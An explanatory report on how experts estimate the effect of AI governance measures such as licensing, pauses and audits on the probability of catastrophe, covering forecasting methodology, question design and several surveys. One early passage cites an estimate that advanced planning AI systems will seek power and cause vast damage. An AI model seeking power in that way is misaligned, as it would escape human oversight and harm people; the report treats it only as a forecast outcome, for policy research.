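# Expert estimates of how governance measures change the probability of an AI catastrophe

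## What does it mean to say that a policy changes the probability of an AI catastrophe?

An AI catastrophe is an event in which artificial intelligence causes harm on a very large scale through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Researchers and forecasters have published many estimates of how likely such an event is, but far fewer of how much a particular law or rule would change that likelihood. A government choosing between laws would need the second kind of estimate.

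Anyone who estimates how much a measure changes the probability of an AI catastrophe has to specify the measure, what counts as a catastrophe, and what "change" means. The last is easy to get wrong, because the probability of a catastrophe after learning that a government has adopted a measure can differ considerably from the probability if the government simply imposed it.

### Measures, respondents and outcomes

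Licensing is one of the five kinds of measure that come up most often. It requires a developer to get the government's permission before training or releasing a powerful model. A US presidential order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing". Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two models made by Anthropic, which took them out of public access. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the country now has licensing in all but name.

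*Compute reporting* requires developers to tell the government about training runs that use a large amount of calculation, or compute. It lets officials see who is building what without forbidding anything. A *pause* temporarily stops the development of the most powerful models. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called for a six-month pause in a 2023 open letter.

*Evaluation mandates* require tests of a model or outside checks on a developer's safety practices. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill, would bar the deployment of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations unless its developer complied with an Energy Department evaluation programme, according to LegisLetter's summary. The *FRONTIER Act*, a US House of Representatives bill from July 2026, would require large developers to hire an independent auditor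 every year. *Open-weight restrictions* limit the publication of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

Studies also differ in whom they ask to judge these measures. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI experts in a Delphi study, in which anonymous panelists answer in rounds, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. It also surveyed 22 superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics.

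AI safety researchers, who work on keeping AI systems under human control, are often cited individually, each for a published estimate. Joseph Carlsmith built his from four steps, which Rose Hadshar sets out in a post about the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. He gave 65% to powerful planning systems becoming feasible by 2070, 80% to strong incentives to deploy them, 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and 65% to some of them then seeking power in ways that cause, say, a trillion dollars of damage. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so multiplying them gives about a 14% chance that all four happen.

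A trillion dollars of damage is one of many definitions of disaster. The table gives others, including two from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

| Outcome | Period | Experts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | to the end of 2050 | AI experts, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 survey | 62% |
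| An AI-caused catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity | to 2050 | the same panel | 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid |
| A human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 people | 2028 alone | biology and biosecurity experts, Forecasting Research Institute, biorisk study | 0.3% |
| Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society | 2025 to 2030 | AI experts, Saeri and colleagues | 21.5% (a mean; the rest are medians) |
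| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | by 2030; by 2100 | AI experts in the 2022 tournament, Hadshar | 0.35%; 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | by 2100 | AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 3% |

The 62% and the 5% at the top differ because they rest on different definitions of catastrophe. The same panel gave both estimates in the same weeks, so neither temperament nor timing explains the gap. Definitions also account for much of the roughly sixtyfold difference between Saeri and colleagues' 21.5% and the tournament's 0.35%, although both periods end in 2030. A loss of $100 billion was enough to count in the Delphi study, whereas the tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues warn that this makes the comparison difficult.

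The epidemic figure covers only one year, and a constant annual risk of 0.3% would come to about 1.5% over five years. It also counts any epidemic that people cause, whether or not AI contributed.

No fixed factor converts an estimate for one outcome into an estimate for another. In the tournament, the AI experts' estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 was four times their estimate for extinction. The superforecasters' estimates were 2.13% and 0.38%, a ratio of between five and six. Policy makes conversion harder still, because a measure can affect one outcome more than another. For example, a law that requires makers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers reduces the risk of epidemics but does very little about a model that escapes its developer's control.

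A reduction in the probability of one outcome also can't be treated as a reduction in the probability of another. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to imagine "pragmatic" mitigation, the panel's estimate of the probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell by about 10 percentage points. The tournament's AI experts put the total risk by 2030 at only 0.35%, so no measure could reduce it by more than 0.35 of a percentage point. Legal definitions also differ. The U.S. House of Representatives bill sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage.

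### The risk shift

The *risk shift* of a measure is a difference between two probabilities of the same defined catastrophe:

**risk shift = P(catastrophe if the measure is imposed) − P(catastrophe if it is not)**

If a catastrophe has a probability of 20% without a measure and 10% with it, the risk shift is −10 percentage points. This is an absolute reduction of 10 points and a relative reduction of 50%. A positive risk shift means that the measure makes the catastrophe more likely. The *baseline* is the world without the measure. It may differ from the present, since companies may add safeguards on their own and other governments may act.

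Both probabilities are degrees of belief. Saeri and colleagues describe theirs as summaries of what experts think, not as calibrated frequencies. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a sceptical essay, argues that forecasters of AI extinction have no comparable past events and no reliable theory to work from, so their numbers are guesses that a government cannot use to justify restrictive measures such as limits on open models. If that is right, the difference between two such numbers is at least as unreliable as either number alone. Someone who accepts this objection to relying on the estimates may still want to know which quantity a forecaster was trying to estimate.

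### Imposing a measure and hearing of its adoption

The "if" in the definition is about cause and effect, which conditional probability does not isolate. The conditional probability P(A | B), which equals P(A and B) divided by P(B), measures how likely A is given that we have learned B is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the second because the result is evidence about the bias, even though the first toss does not affect the second.

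In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished how good it would be to learn that an act had been done from the act's efficacy in bringing about what the agent wants. Philosophers still disagree about which should guide choice in certain puzzle cases. A legislature that wants to know what its vote would do is asking about efficacy.

The distinction is just as familiar in the statistics of policy. *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (2013) contrasts the demand for coffee to expect on observing a price of $7 with the demand if an outside intervention had fixed the price at $7. An analyst can learn about the forces that produced a price from an observed price but not from one set by decree, and will get those forces wrong by treating the two alike. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight uses the standard notation,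 P(A | B) for observing B and P(A | do(B)) for doing B. A risk shift is a difference between two probabilities of the second kind.

The distinction matters for AI policy because governments often act when something has alarmed them. The export controls of June 2026 came two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had formidable hacking abilities. Someone who heard about the controls but had missed the announcement could reasonably have concluded that AI had become more dangerous, even though the controls would not have caused the danger. News of a measure can also make it seem more effective than it is. A treaty between the United States and China on large training runs would be a sign that the two governments were cooperating, and their cooperation might lower the risk with or without the treaty.

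For example, participants in a 2023 workshop run by the forecasting platform Metaculus put the chance of US restrictions on training compute by 2025 at 30% if a moderate AI disaster happened first and at 10% if none did. To count as moderate, a disaster only had to draw a public statement of concern from a head of state, minister or similar official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

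The calculation also needs a probability for the disaster itself. This example uses an invented 30%, because the workshop's own forecast of 80% ran to 2030 and does not fit the earlier deadline. Out of 1,000 possible futures, the disaster then happens in 300, and the United States restricts compute in 30% of those, or 90. It also restricts compute in 10% of the 700 futures without a disaster, or 70.

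| | Restrictions | No restrictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| No disaster | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Suppose that someone learns only that the restrictions came in. They must be in one of 160 futures, and 90 of those contain the disaster, so its probability is 90/160, or about 56%. If they learn instead that no restrictions came in, the probability is 210/840, or 25%. This gap of 31 points does not show that compute restrictions more than double the risk of a disaster.

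The restrictions caused none of it, because in this set-up the disaster comes first and prompts the government to act. If the government had chosen at random whether to impose restrictions, disasters would occur in 30% of futures either way, and the risk shift would be zero.

A different invented starting point would change the size of the gap but not its direction. With a starting point of 10%, for instance, the two probabilities are 25% and 8%. The direction depends on the workshop's own figures of 30% and 10%, which imply that news of restrictions triples the odds of a disaster, whatever the odds were before.

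The same mechanism can hide a real benefit. In an extension of the example, again with invented numbers, the chance of a later catastrophe without restrictions is 10% in futures that had the moderate disaster and 2% in the others, because the disaster was a symptom of more dangerous technology. Restrictions cut either chance by a quarter, to 7.5% and 1.5%. If the government imposed them in every future, the overall risk would fall from 4.4% to 3.3%. But when the government imposes them in the ordinary way, more often than not after a disaster, 4.9% of the futures with restrictions end in catastrophe, against 4.0% of those without. A forecaster who correctly answered "how likely is a catastrophe, given restrictions?" would therefore report a higher risk with restrictions than without, even though the restrictions reduce the risk.

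A law and a disaster can also be correlated because they share a cause, even when the law comes first. In an example from *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, an early treatment of the problem, whether Kim Jong-un still leads North Korea affects both who wins an American election and whether the United States suffers a nuclear attack. The two are therefore correlated, although neither causes the other.

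How serious this bias is depends on when people make their forecasts. The economist Robin Hanson, who long ago proposed that organisations use markets in conditional bets to help make decisions, replies to Dynomight in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias arises only when new information arrives after a price is set and the decision then responds to that information. He says that bets placed just before the decision, with insiders free to trade, avoid the bias, as do decisions made at random. That is a fair answer for a company board about to vote. It helps less with forecasts about AI laws that a legislature may not take up for years, because much can be learned in the meantime. Dynomight would keep conditional forecasts but treat them with the same suspicion as observational statistics.

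### Approval, rated effectiveness and shifts in probability

Research on AI policy has measured three things, only one of which is a change in the probability of a catastrophe. The simplest is approval, or whether people want a policy. According to Metaculus, the pause letter collected over 25,000 signatures within five weeks. One signatory may have thought a pause would halve the risk of extinction, another that it would barely reduce it, and a third may have been worried about jobs. Agreement surveys measure approval in more detail by asking people to rate on a scale how much they agree that governments should adopt a policy, but these ratings still aren't probabilities.

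Rated effectiveness comes closer, since it concerns what a measure would do. A respondent scores how well the measure would work, perhaps from 1 to 5. But the scale has no units, so one person who answers 4 may have in mind a fall from 40% to 20% and another a fall from 0.4% to 0.2%. The Delphi panel's ratings of severity, though they are not ratings of policies, show that risks with similar scores can have quite different chances of leading to the worst outcome. On a five-point scale, false information averaged 3.44 and weapons and cyberattacks 3.49, but the same experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe and weapons and cyberattacks 21.0%.

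To measure how a policy changes the probability of a defined outcome, a researcher needs the probability with the policy and without it. In its biorisk study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic was then 1.25%, or 0.4% with a package of safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Both estimates assume the same AI capability, so the experts could not treat the safeguards as evidence of how capable AI had become.

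Saeri and colleagues also compared two scenarios, but their "measure" was whatever pragmatic and cost-effective efforts companies and governments might make. They acknowledge that different experts may have pictured different policies, so the shift in their figures can't be attributed to a particular law.

Some differences between probability estimates look like risk shifts but don't involve any governance measure. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid and at 2% if it is slow. This 8-point difference may not equal the effect of a law that slows AI down. Progress might also be slow because the research turned out to be hard, and the dangers when powerful AI is hard to build may differ from those when it is easy to build but illegal.

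## What must a question specify before its answers mean anything?

To estimate what a law would do, a forecaster has to know what it requires, whom it binds, how long it lasts and what would happen without it. If a question doesn't specify all of this, forecasters make their own assumptions. Two people with the same views about AI can then give different answers, and researchers may mistake the difference for a disagreement about risk.

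### The baseline

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% if governments adopt no new AI policy, 14% if they keep adopting minor rules at the current pace, and 10% if they also introduce licensing. How much would licensing lower the risk? Her beliefs support three answers, depending on the baseline. Licensing lowers the risk by 10 points compared with no new policy, and by 4 points compared with minor rules alone. She could also compare it with her own overall estimate, which already allows for the possibility of licensing. If she thinks licensing is as likely as not, that estimate is 12%, and licensing lowers it by only 2 points.

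AI companies often assess their own products by *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to some baseline, so they also have to specify the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the models available in 2023, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. As of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models.

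*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Under a post-AI baseline, every new model can look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. If ten successive models each add one point of risk, the increase measured at the tenth is one point relative to the ninth but ten points relative to 2023.

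A question about banning open-weight models has to state what people can already download when the ban begins. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. By that standard, a ban on next year's open models might achieve very little. But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against judging each open release by comparison with the one before, because the risk could then grow without limit. A forecaster who imagines a ban on the whole series will expect a larger benefit than one who imagines a ban on the latest model alone.

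A question must also specify whether it asks about an absolute or a relative change in risk. "By how many percent would this law cut the risk?" could mean either. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing increases in risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by asking for the probability of a catastrophe with and without the law, then calculating the difference themselves.

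### The terms of the measure

A question can easily underspecify what a law requires, because familiar phrases such as "developers must follow a safety framework" cover very different obligations. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and many of the commitments used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would have scored 54%. One forecaster may therefore picture a law that enforces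 companies' current frameworks, while another pictures a law that enforces much stricter ones.

Which countries a measure covers can matter even more. In an example adapted from the discussion under the forum post *marginal risk is bs*, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. If the developers are in different countries, a national law that shuts down one developer lowers the risk by 3.2 percentage points, to 96%, while a treaty that shuts down all three lowers it to zero.

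Forecasters also have to decide whether to assume that companies comply. Suppose a law would cut the risk by 8 percentage points if every developer complied and by nothing if they moved their work abroad. A forecaster who assumes compliance will answer 8 points, while one who gives it a one-in-four chance will answer 2. One company's violation might also lead others to follow. In 2025, the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI allowed them to relax their safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without comparable safeguards, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the total risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues point out that companies can easily misjudge a competitor's safeguards, partly because some safeguards are secret.

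A measure's estimated effect depends on the combination of its start date, its duration and the forecast horizon. Suppose that from 2030 AI has a constant 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that a two-year pause only delays the start of this danger to 2032. By the end of 2034, the pause has lowered the cumulative risk from 4.9% to 3.0%, a relative reduction of 39%. By the end of 2099, it has lowered it from 50.5% to 49.5%, a relative reduction of 2%. Forecasters would therefore judge the same pause a success or nearly useless depending on whether they were thinking about the next few years or the century.

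How the measure ends matters for the same reason. When it expires, developers might resume where they stopped, or they might have two years' worth of new chips and ideas ready to use. A forecaster might also assume that governments would renew the measure indefinitely.

### Rewriting a question about a pause

"Would a pause reduce AI risk?" is a natural survey question, but it is so vague that almost any answer is defensible. Making it precise requires several additions, each with a drawback.

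"AI risk" could mean anything from job losses to extinction, so researchers have to choose an outcome and a time horizon. They might ask, "Would a pause lower the probability that, before 2051, AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period?" This question leaves out smaller disasters and a permanent loss of human control that kills few people. A minister who worries mainly about cyberattacks will learn little from the answers.

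"A pause" could mean a halt to research, to training or to sales. A question can be more specific by defining it as a ban on training any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Senate's evaluation bill. It should also say that the total covers every stage of training and that existing models can stay on sale. The answers then apply only to that threshold, and they depend on forecasters' predictions of how much developers could achieve below it with better algorithms.

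The choice of countries affects both how realistic the scenario is and how easily forecasters can estimate its effect. The United States could act alone more easily than it could reach an agreement with China, but if only one country has a ban, forecasters must guess whether developers in the other would catch up. Including both countries removes much of that guesswork but makes the scenario considerably less likely.

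A question about verification is more useful if it describes the inspections and penalties and lets forecasters judge how much cheating would remain. It would be simpler to stipulate that everyone complies, but hardly anyone expects that, and a government that legislates for inspections can't guarantee it. Because forecasts that allow for cheating depend on beliefs about policing as well as beliefs about AI, researchers should ask separately how likely a serious violation is.

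The question must also specify how long a pause lasts and what ends it. A fixed two-year pause is easy to describe, but it rules out a pause that lasts until developers meet a safety standard, which might take decades. Finally, the question needs a baseline, which should be a world without the treaty that shares the same history until the treaty takes effect. This keeps forecasters from crediting the treaty with the benefits of good relations between Washington and Beijing. The resulting estimate applies to a world in which the two governments get on well enough to draft a treaty, and the effect might be different in a more hostile one.

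With these additions, the question reads:

> On 1 January 2028, a treaty between the United States and China takes effect. Nobody in either country, and no company based in either country, may train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting all stages of training. Existing models above that level may stay in use, but nobody may train them further. Inspectors from each country may enter any data centre in the other that could complete such a training run within six months, and the host government must close any data centre that breaks the rule. The treaty ends on 31 December 2029 and cannot be extended, and training may then resume at any scale. In the comparison world, everything is the same until 31 December 2027, when the treaty fails for reasons unrelated to AI, and neither country adopts another pause before 2030. In both worlds, all other policies develop as you would expect.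 For each world, what is the probability that, before 1 January 2051, AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period?

With this much detail, two forecasters should picture much the same policy, but that policy is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that any government halts large training runs by 2028, a 20% chance that such a halt covers both the United States and China, a 50% chance that an agreement of this kind includes inspections, and a 20% chance that one with inspections lasts exactly two years. The full scenario then has a probability of 0.2%. A legislature considering a different law would have to guess how far the answer applies to it. Researchers can reduce this problem by also asking versions of the question that change one clause, such as one about the United States alone or one about a four-year treaty.

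A precise question doesn't guarantee agreement either. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent track records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, reports that their answers ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a factor of about four million. The question fixed the place, the weapon and the dates, so the forecasters presumably disagreed mostly about how likely the event was rather than what the question meant.

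### The nuclear study

The Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network have run a detailed survey on the effects of several policies, though it concerned nuclear war rather than AI. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, questioned 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, of whom 148 completed both parts. Participants estimated the probability that, by 2045, incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

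Every participant in the second part judged six general policies and three specific to one rivalry, such as the one between India and Pakistan. The researchers described each policy's background, the actions it required and its deadline. For the test ban treaty, for example, every nuclear-armed state had to ratify by 1 January 2030 and pass laws providing for monitoring and inspections.

Participants then said whether and how each policy would change their forecast of a catastrophe. The researchers told them to count only the policy's causal effects, not what its adoption would reveal about the state of the world. The table shows the median answers for the six general policies. The reductions are relative, and the last column assumes a non-profit receives $500 million to promote the policy.

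| Policy | Risk reduction, experts | Risk reduction, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance with funding, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network among all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 25% |
| Reviews by all nuclear-armed states of how they might launch by accident or mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Joint AI risk framework and moratorium on high-risk AI in nuclear command systems, for the US, Russia, China, France and the UK | 20% | 7% | 20% | 30% |
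| Test ban treaty ratified by all nuclear-armed states | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 10% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| Treaty against producing new material for weapons, signed by the same five states, India and Pakistan | 9% | 3% | 5% | 6.5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | not asked | not asked |

The experts' median reduction in risk was 0.85 percentage points for the communications network and 2 points for the whole package. These figures can't be calculated from the table. For example, the median relative reduction for the weapons-material treaty was 9%, which would be 0.45 points if applied to the experts' median risk estimate of 5%, but the median reduction in points was only 0.01. The median relative reduction and the median point reduction can come from different people with very different starting estimates, so a study should publish both.

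The researchers used a within-person design, asking each person how a policy would change their own forecast. In a split-sample design, one random group would estimate the risk with the policy and another the risk without it. The experts' forecasts of catastrophe had a standard deviation of 18.4 points. Splitting the 110 experts into two equal groups would have given the difference between the groups' averages a standard error of about 3.5 points, four times the median effect of the communications network. Reducing the standard error to half of that effect would have required roughly 3,750 experts in each group.

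Asking the same person to estimate the risk with and without a policy can bias the answers. Someone who has just written 10% for a world without the policy may adjust only slightly from that number, or may assume that the researchers expect a difference and supply one. Researchers can measure these effects by randomising which world comes first and the order of the policies. They can also compare only each person's first answer, which amounts to a small split-sample study within the larger one.

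Asking one person for several related probabilities also lets researchers check them for consistency. The study's first part covered events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and participants estimated the overall risk, the risk if the event happened, and the risk if it didn't. The overall figure must fall between the other two. Of the 151 participants, 50 gave at least one forecast that failed this check or contradicted their written reasons, but the researchers discarded fewer than 5% of all forecasts. The rule applies to ordinary conditional forecasts, but it need not hold for forecasts of the effects of a policy imposed from outside.

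The experts' separate estimates of how much each of the six policies would reduce the risk add up to 94%. If each policy instead removed its share of the risk left by the others, the six together would remove about 65%. The experts' median estimate for all six as a package was only 50%, so they apparently thought that some policies would reduce the same risk. Superforecasters' estimates show no such discount for overlap. Their separate reductions add up to 43%, or 36% if each applies to the remaining risk, and their median for the package was 42%. Combining medians is only a rough check, but it shows that a study can't safely estimate the effect of a broad bill from answers about its parts. Questions about a single measure should also specify which other measures are already in force.

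Asking how likely a measure is to be adopted, as well as how much it would reduce the risk, helps people choose where to spend effort. By the experts' median estimate, the $500 million would raise the chance of a communications network by 10 percentage points, and the network would cut the risk by a quarter, so the expected relative reduction is about 2.5%. Williams, Karger and colleagues advise against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because much of the benefit may come from preventing wars far deadlier than their threshold. The two questions about accident reviews also used different deadlines, since participants judged the effect of reviews completed by January 2026 but the chance that governments would complete them by January 2029.

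A question should specify whether it is about a measure's adoption or its effect, because the two are easy to confuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project in which professional forecasters at Metaculus estimate how likely various confidence-building measures are to succeed. Success could mean that governments sign a measure or that the measure prevents a war.

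Participants also explained their answers in writing, with a median of about 4,200 words each. Some of these explanations reveal assumptions that can't be seen in the numbers alone. Some sceptics doubted that states would use the communications network, even though its description stipulated that all nuclear-armed states would be "actively participating" by 2030. Others gave accident reviews little credit because governments already conduct their own, a point about the baseline. 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought that the change to the president's launch authority would increase the risk, arguing that it would slow the American response in a crisis and weaken deterrence.

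### What an AI version would have to change

The nuclear study measured each policy against the participant's overall forecast, which already includes some chance that governments adopt the policy. This makes little difference for an unlikely policy. If the communications network has a 15% chance of adoption, and adoption is otherwise unrelated to the risk, a 25% reduction from the overall forecast is a 28% reduction from the risk without the network. If the chance of adoption were 50%, the same answer would imply a 40% reduction. Some AI measures are much closer to adoption than a new nuclear treaty, so an AI survey should ask directly for the risk without the measure.

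A question should also specify the state of the technology. Unlike nuclear weapons, the AI systems that a law would govern in 2028 don't exist yet, so one forecaster may imagine slightly better versions of today's models while another imagines systems that do most AI research themselves. Researchers could describe the capabilities that exist when the measure begins, or ask for separate answers at two levels of capability. They would also need a panel or a rule to decide whether AI caused a disaster, which is far harder to establish than whether a nuclear explosion did.

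Questions should specify how a measure is enforced and how it can end in more detail than the nuclear descriptions did. The policy on AI in nuclear command systems counted as implemented if the five states had approved a risk framework and declared a moratorium on some uses by 1 January 2027. It didn't require inspections or set a minimum duration, and it left the five states to agree on which uses were high-risk. Participants could reasonably have imagined anything from a symbolic declaration to a lasting ban.

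An AI survey would also need to choose its policies and participants carefully. Williams, Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the policies in their nuclear survey leaned towards reducing arsenals, although some experts think that stronger arsenals would make war less likely. An AI survey could include measures that opponents of regulation expect to reduce risk, such as public funding for cyberdefence or fewer restrictions on open models. The nuclear survey was available only in English and drew few participants from eastern Europe or East Asia. A similar gap would seriously weaken a study of a treaty with China, because forecasts depend heavily on whether the Chinese government would comply.

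All this would lengthen a survey that already took the median participant nine hours. One solution is for everyone to answer the same core question about each measure, in both worlds, while random subgroups receive versions with a different threshold, set of countries or ending. The difference between each person's two answers would give their estimate of the measure's effect. Comparing subgroups would show how much the estimates depend on the details, though detecting small differences would require a large sample.

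## What do surveys of agreement with safety measures show, and what do they leave out?

Most researchers who survey experts about AI policy take up far less than nine hours of their time. They give the experts a list of measures and ask how strongly they agree that companies or governments should adopt each one, or that it would work. The results can look contradictory. Experts put outside audits of AI models near the top in two surveys and near the bottom in a third. Much of the difference is probably because the researchers asked them to judge different things.

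### Two surveys that favoured audits

*New Survey*, a post by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, describes the earlier of the two surveys, from 2023. The researchers invited 92 experts from universities, civil society and AI companies, and 51 replied. They chose people for their publications, positions and likely willingness to take part. Respondents rated their agreement with up to 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, on a five-point scale scored from −2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree". AGI labs are companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

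Almost all respondents agreed with almost all of the proposed safety practices. The mean score was 1.39, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed disagreement. 98% of respondents agreed with each of five practices: assessing risks before releasing a model, testing it for dangerous capabilities, commissioning a third-party audit, restricting how people may use it, and hiring outsiders to attack it. The least popular practice, notifying other labs before a release, still had a positive mean score.

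The wording made agreement easy. Under three of the statements, labs should establish "appropriate safety restrictions", pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", and not open-source powerful models unless they can show that doing so is "sufficiently safe". A person can endorse all three whether they think every current model is too dangerous to release or that none is.

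The practices' ranking is more informative than their scores. Third-party audits ranked 3rd out of 50, pausing on dangerous capabilities 16th, and the limit on open-sourcing 37th. Registering large training runs with a government body, a form of compute reporting, ranked 43rd. Experts could have ranked registration low because they think it does little by itself to reduce risk, but they could also have done so for reasons unrelated to its effect on risk, such as distrust of governments or concern about exposing commercial secrets.

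The results also depend on who answered. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind. Company staff agreed more strongly on average (1.54) than people from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). People close to the technology may see its dangers more clearly, or the researchers may have mostly invited company staff who already worked on safety. Another 41 people were invited but didn't reply. If all of them had opposed a practice that 50 of the 51 respondents (98%) supported, its support among everyone invited would have been 54%, though such uniform opposition is unlikely.

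*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) came closer to asking about risk itself. It surveyed 76 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The experts considered 27 measures that providers of large general-purpose models could implement, and rated how far they agreed that each would effectively reduce four kinds of harm named in the European Union's AI Act. The table shows the results for five of the measures. Each range runs from the lowest agreement for any of the four harms to the highest.

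| Measure | Experts who agreed it would effectively reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk, set by a third party, that trigger a halt | 51–78% |

The 91% is a share of experts, not a reduction in risk. It includes experts who expected incident reporting to prevent most disasters as well as those who expected it to prevent a few.

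Some of this support comes from how the researchers built the list. They chose measures partly because experts had already recommended them for similar risks and because the measures could plausibly reduce risk. For audits and risk assessments, among others, they cite earlier work by Schuett and colleagues. They then refined a longer list of 37 measures after 15 people at an AI safety conference had rated it. A measure that most experts would have considered useless was therefore unlikely to make the final list.

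Each expert also picked a preferred combination of at most ten of the 27 measures. The three measures at the top of the table each appeared in more than 40% of these combinations. That threshold is only slightly above 37%, the share in which the average measure would appear if every expert chose ten.

The ratings assume that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. These assumptions matter for comparison with other surveys, and Uuk and colleagues list them among the study's limitations, along with the small share of respondents from industry (7.9%). The experts could say that a measure was not technically feasible, and no more than 9% did so for any measure. That option did not cover whether a parliament would pass the measure, which was a major concern for an American panel a few months later.

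### The RAND panel

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports an online Delphi study of 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, the experts evaluated 11 categories of legal and policy measures against catastrophes that included cyberattacks, the misuse of AI to make biological weapons, and loss of human control. RAND, a US research institute, published the study on 25 March 2026, more than a year after questioning the experts.

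The panel was far less enthusiastic than the respondents to the two earlier surveys. It considered most of the categories uncertain in both desirability and feasibility. It saw the most promise in incentives to find and disclose risks and in voluntary safety standards, and the least in mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government-imposed restrictions on actors. The experts also thought that the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic AI risks within five to ten years.

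Romanosky and colleagues conclude that progress may depend on state governments and voluntary efforts. They suggest well-structured disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from legal action when they test a company's models in good faith. These suggestions are sensible if Congress won't act, but they are less useful to a member of Congress who wants to know what would happen if it did.

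For a law to reduce the risk, it has to pass, it has to change developers' incentives, and their new behaviour has to make a catastrophe less likely. An expert who rates a measure as unpromising may doubt any of these steps. In the table's invented example, an expert expects mandatory audits to be very effective but thinks they have almost no chance of becoming law.

| | Mandatory audits | Voluntary standards |
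|---|---|---|
| Fall in the probability of catastrophe if adopted | 3 points | 0.2 points |
| Chance of adoption | 5% | 80% |
| Expected fall | 0.15 points | 0.16 points |

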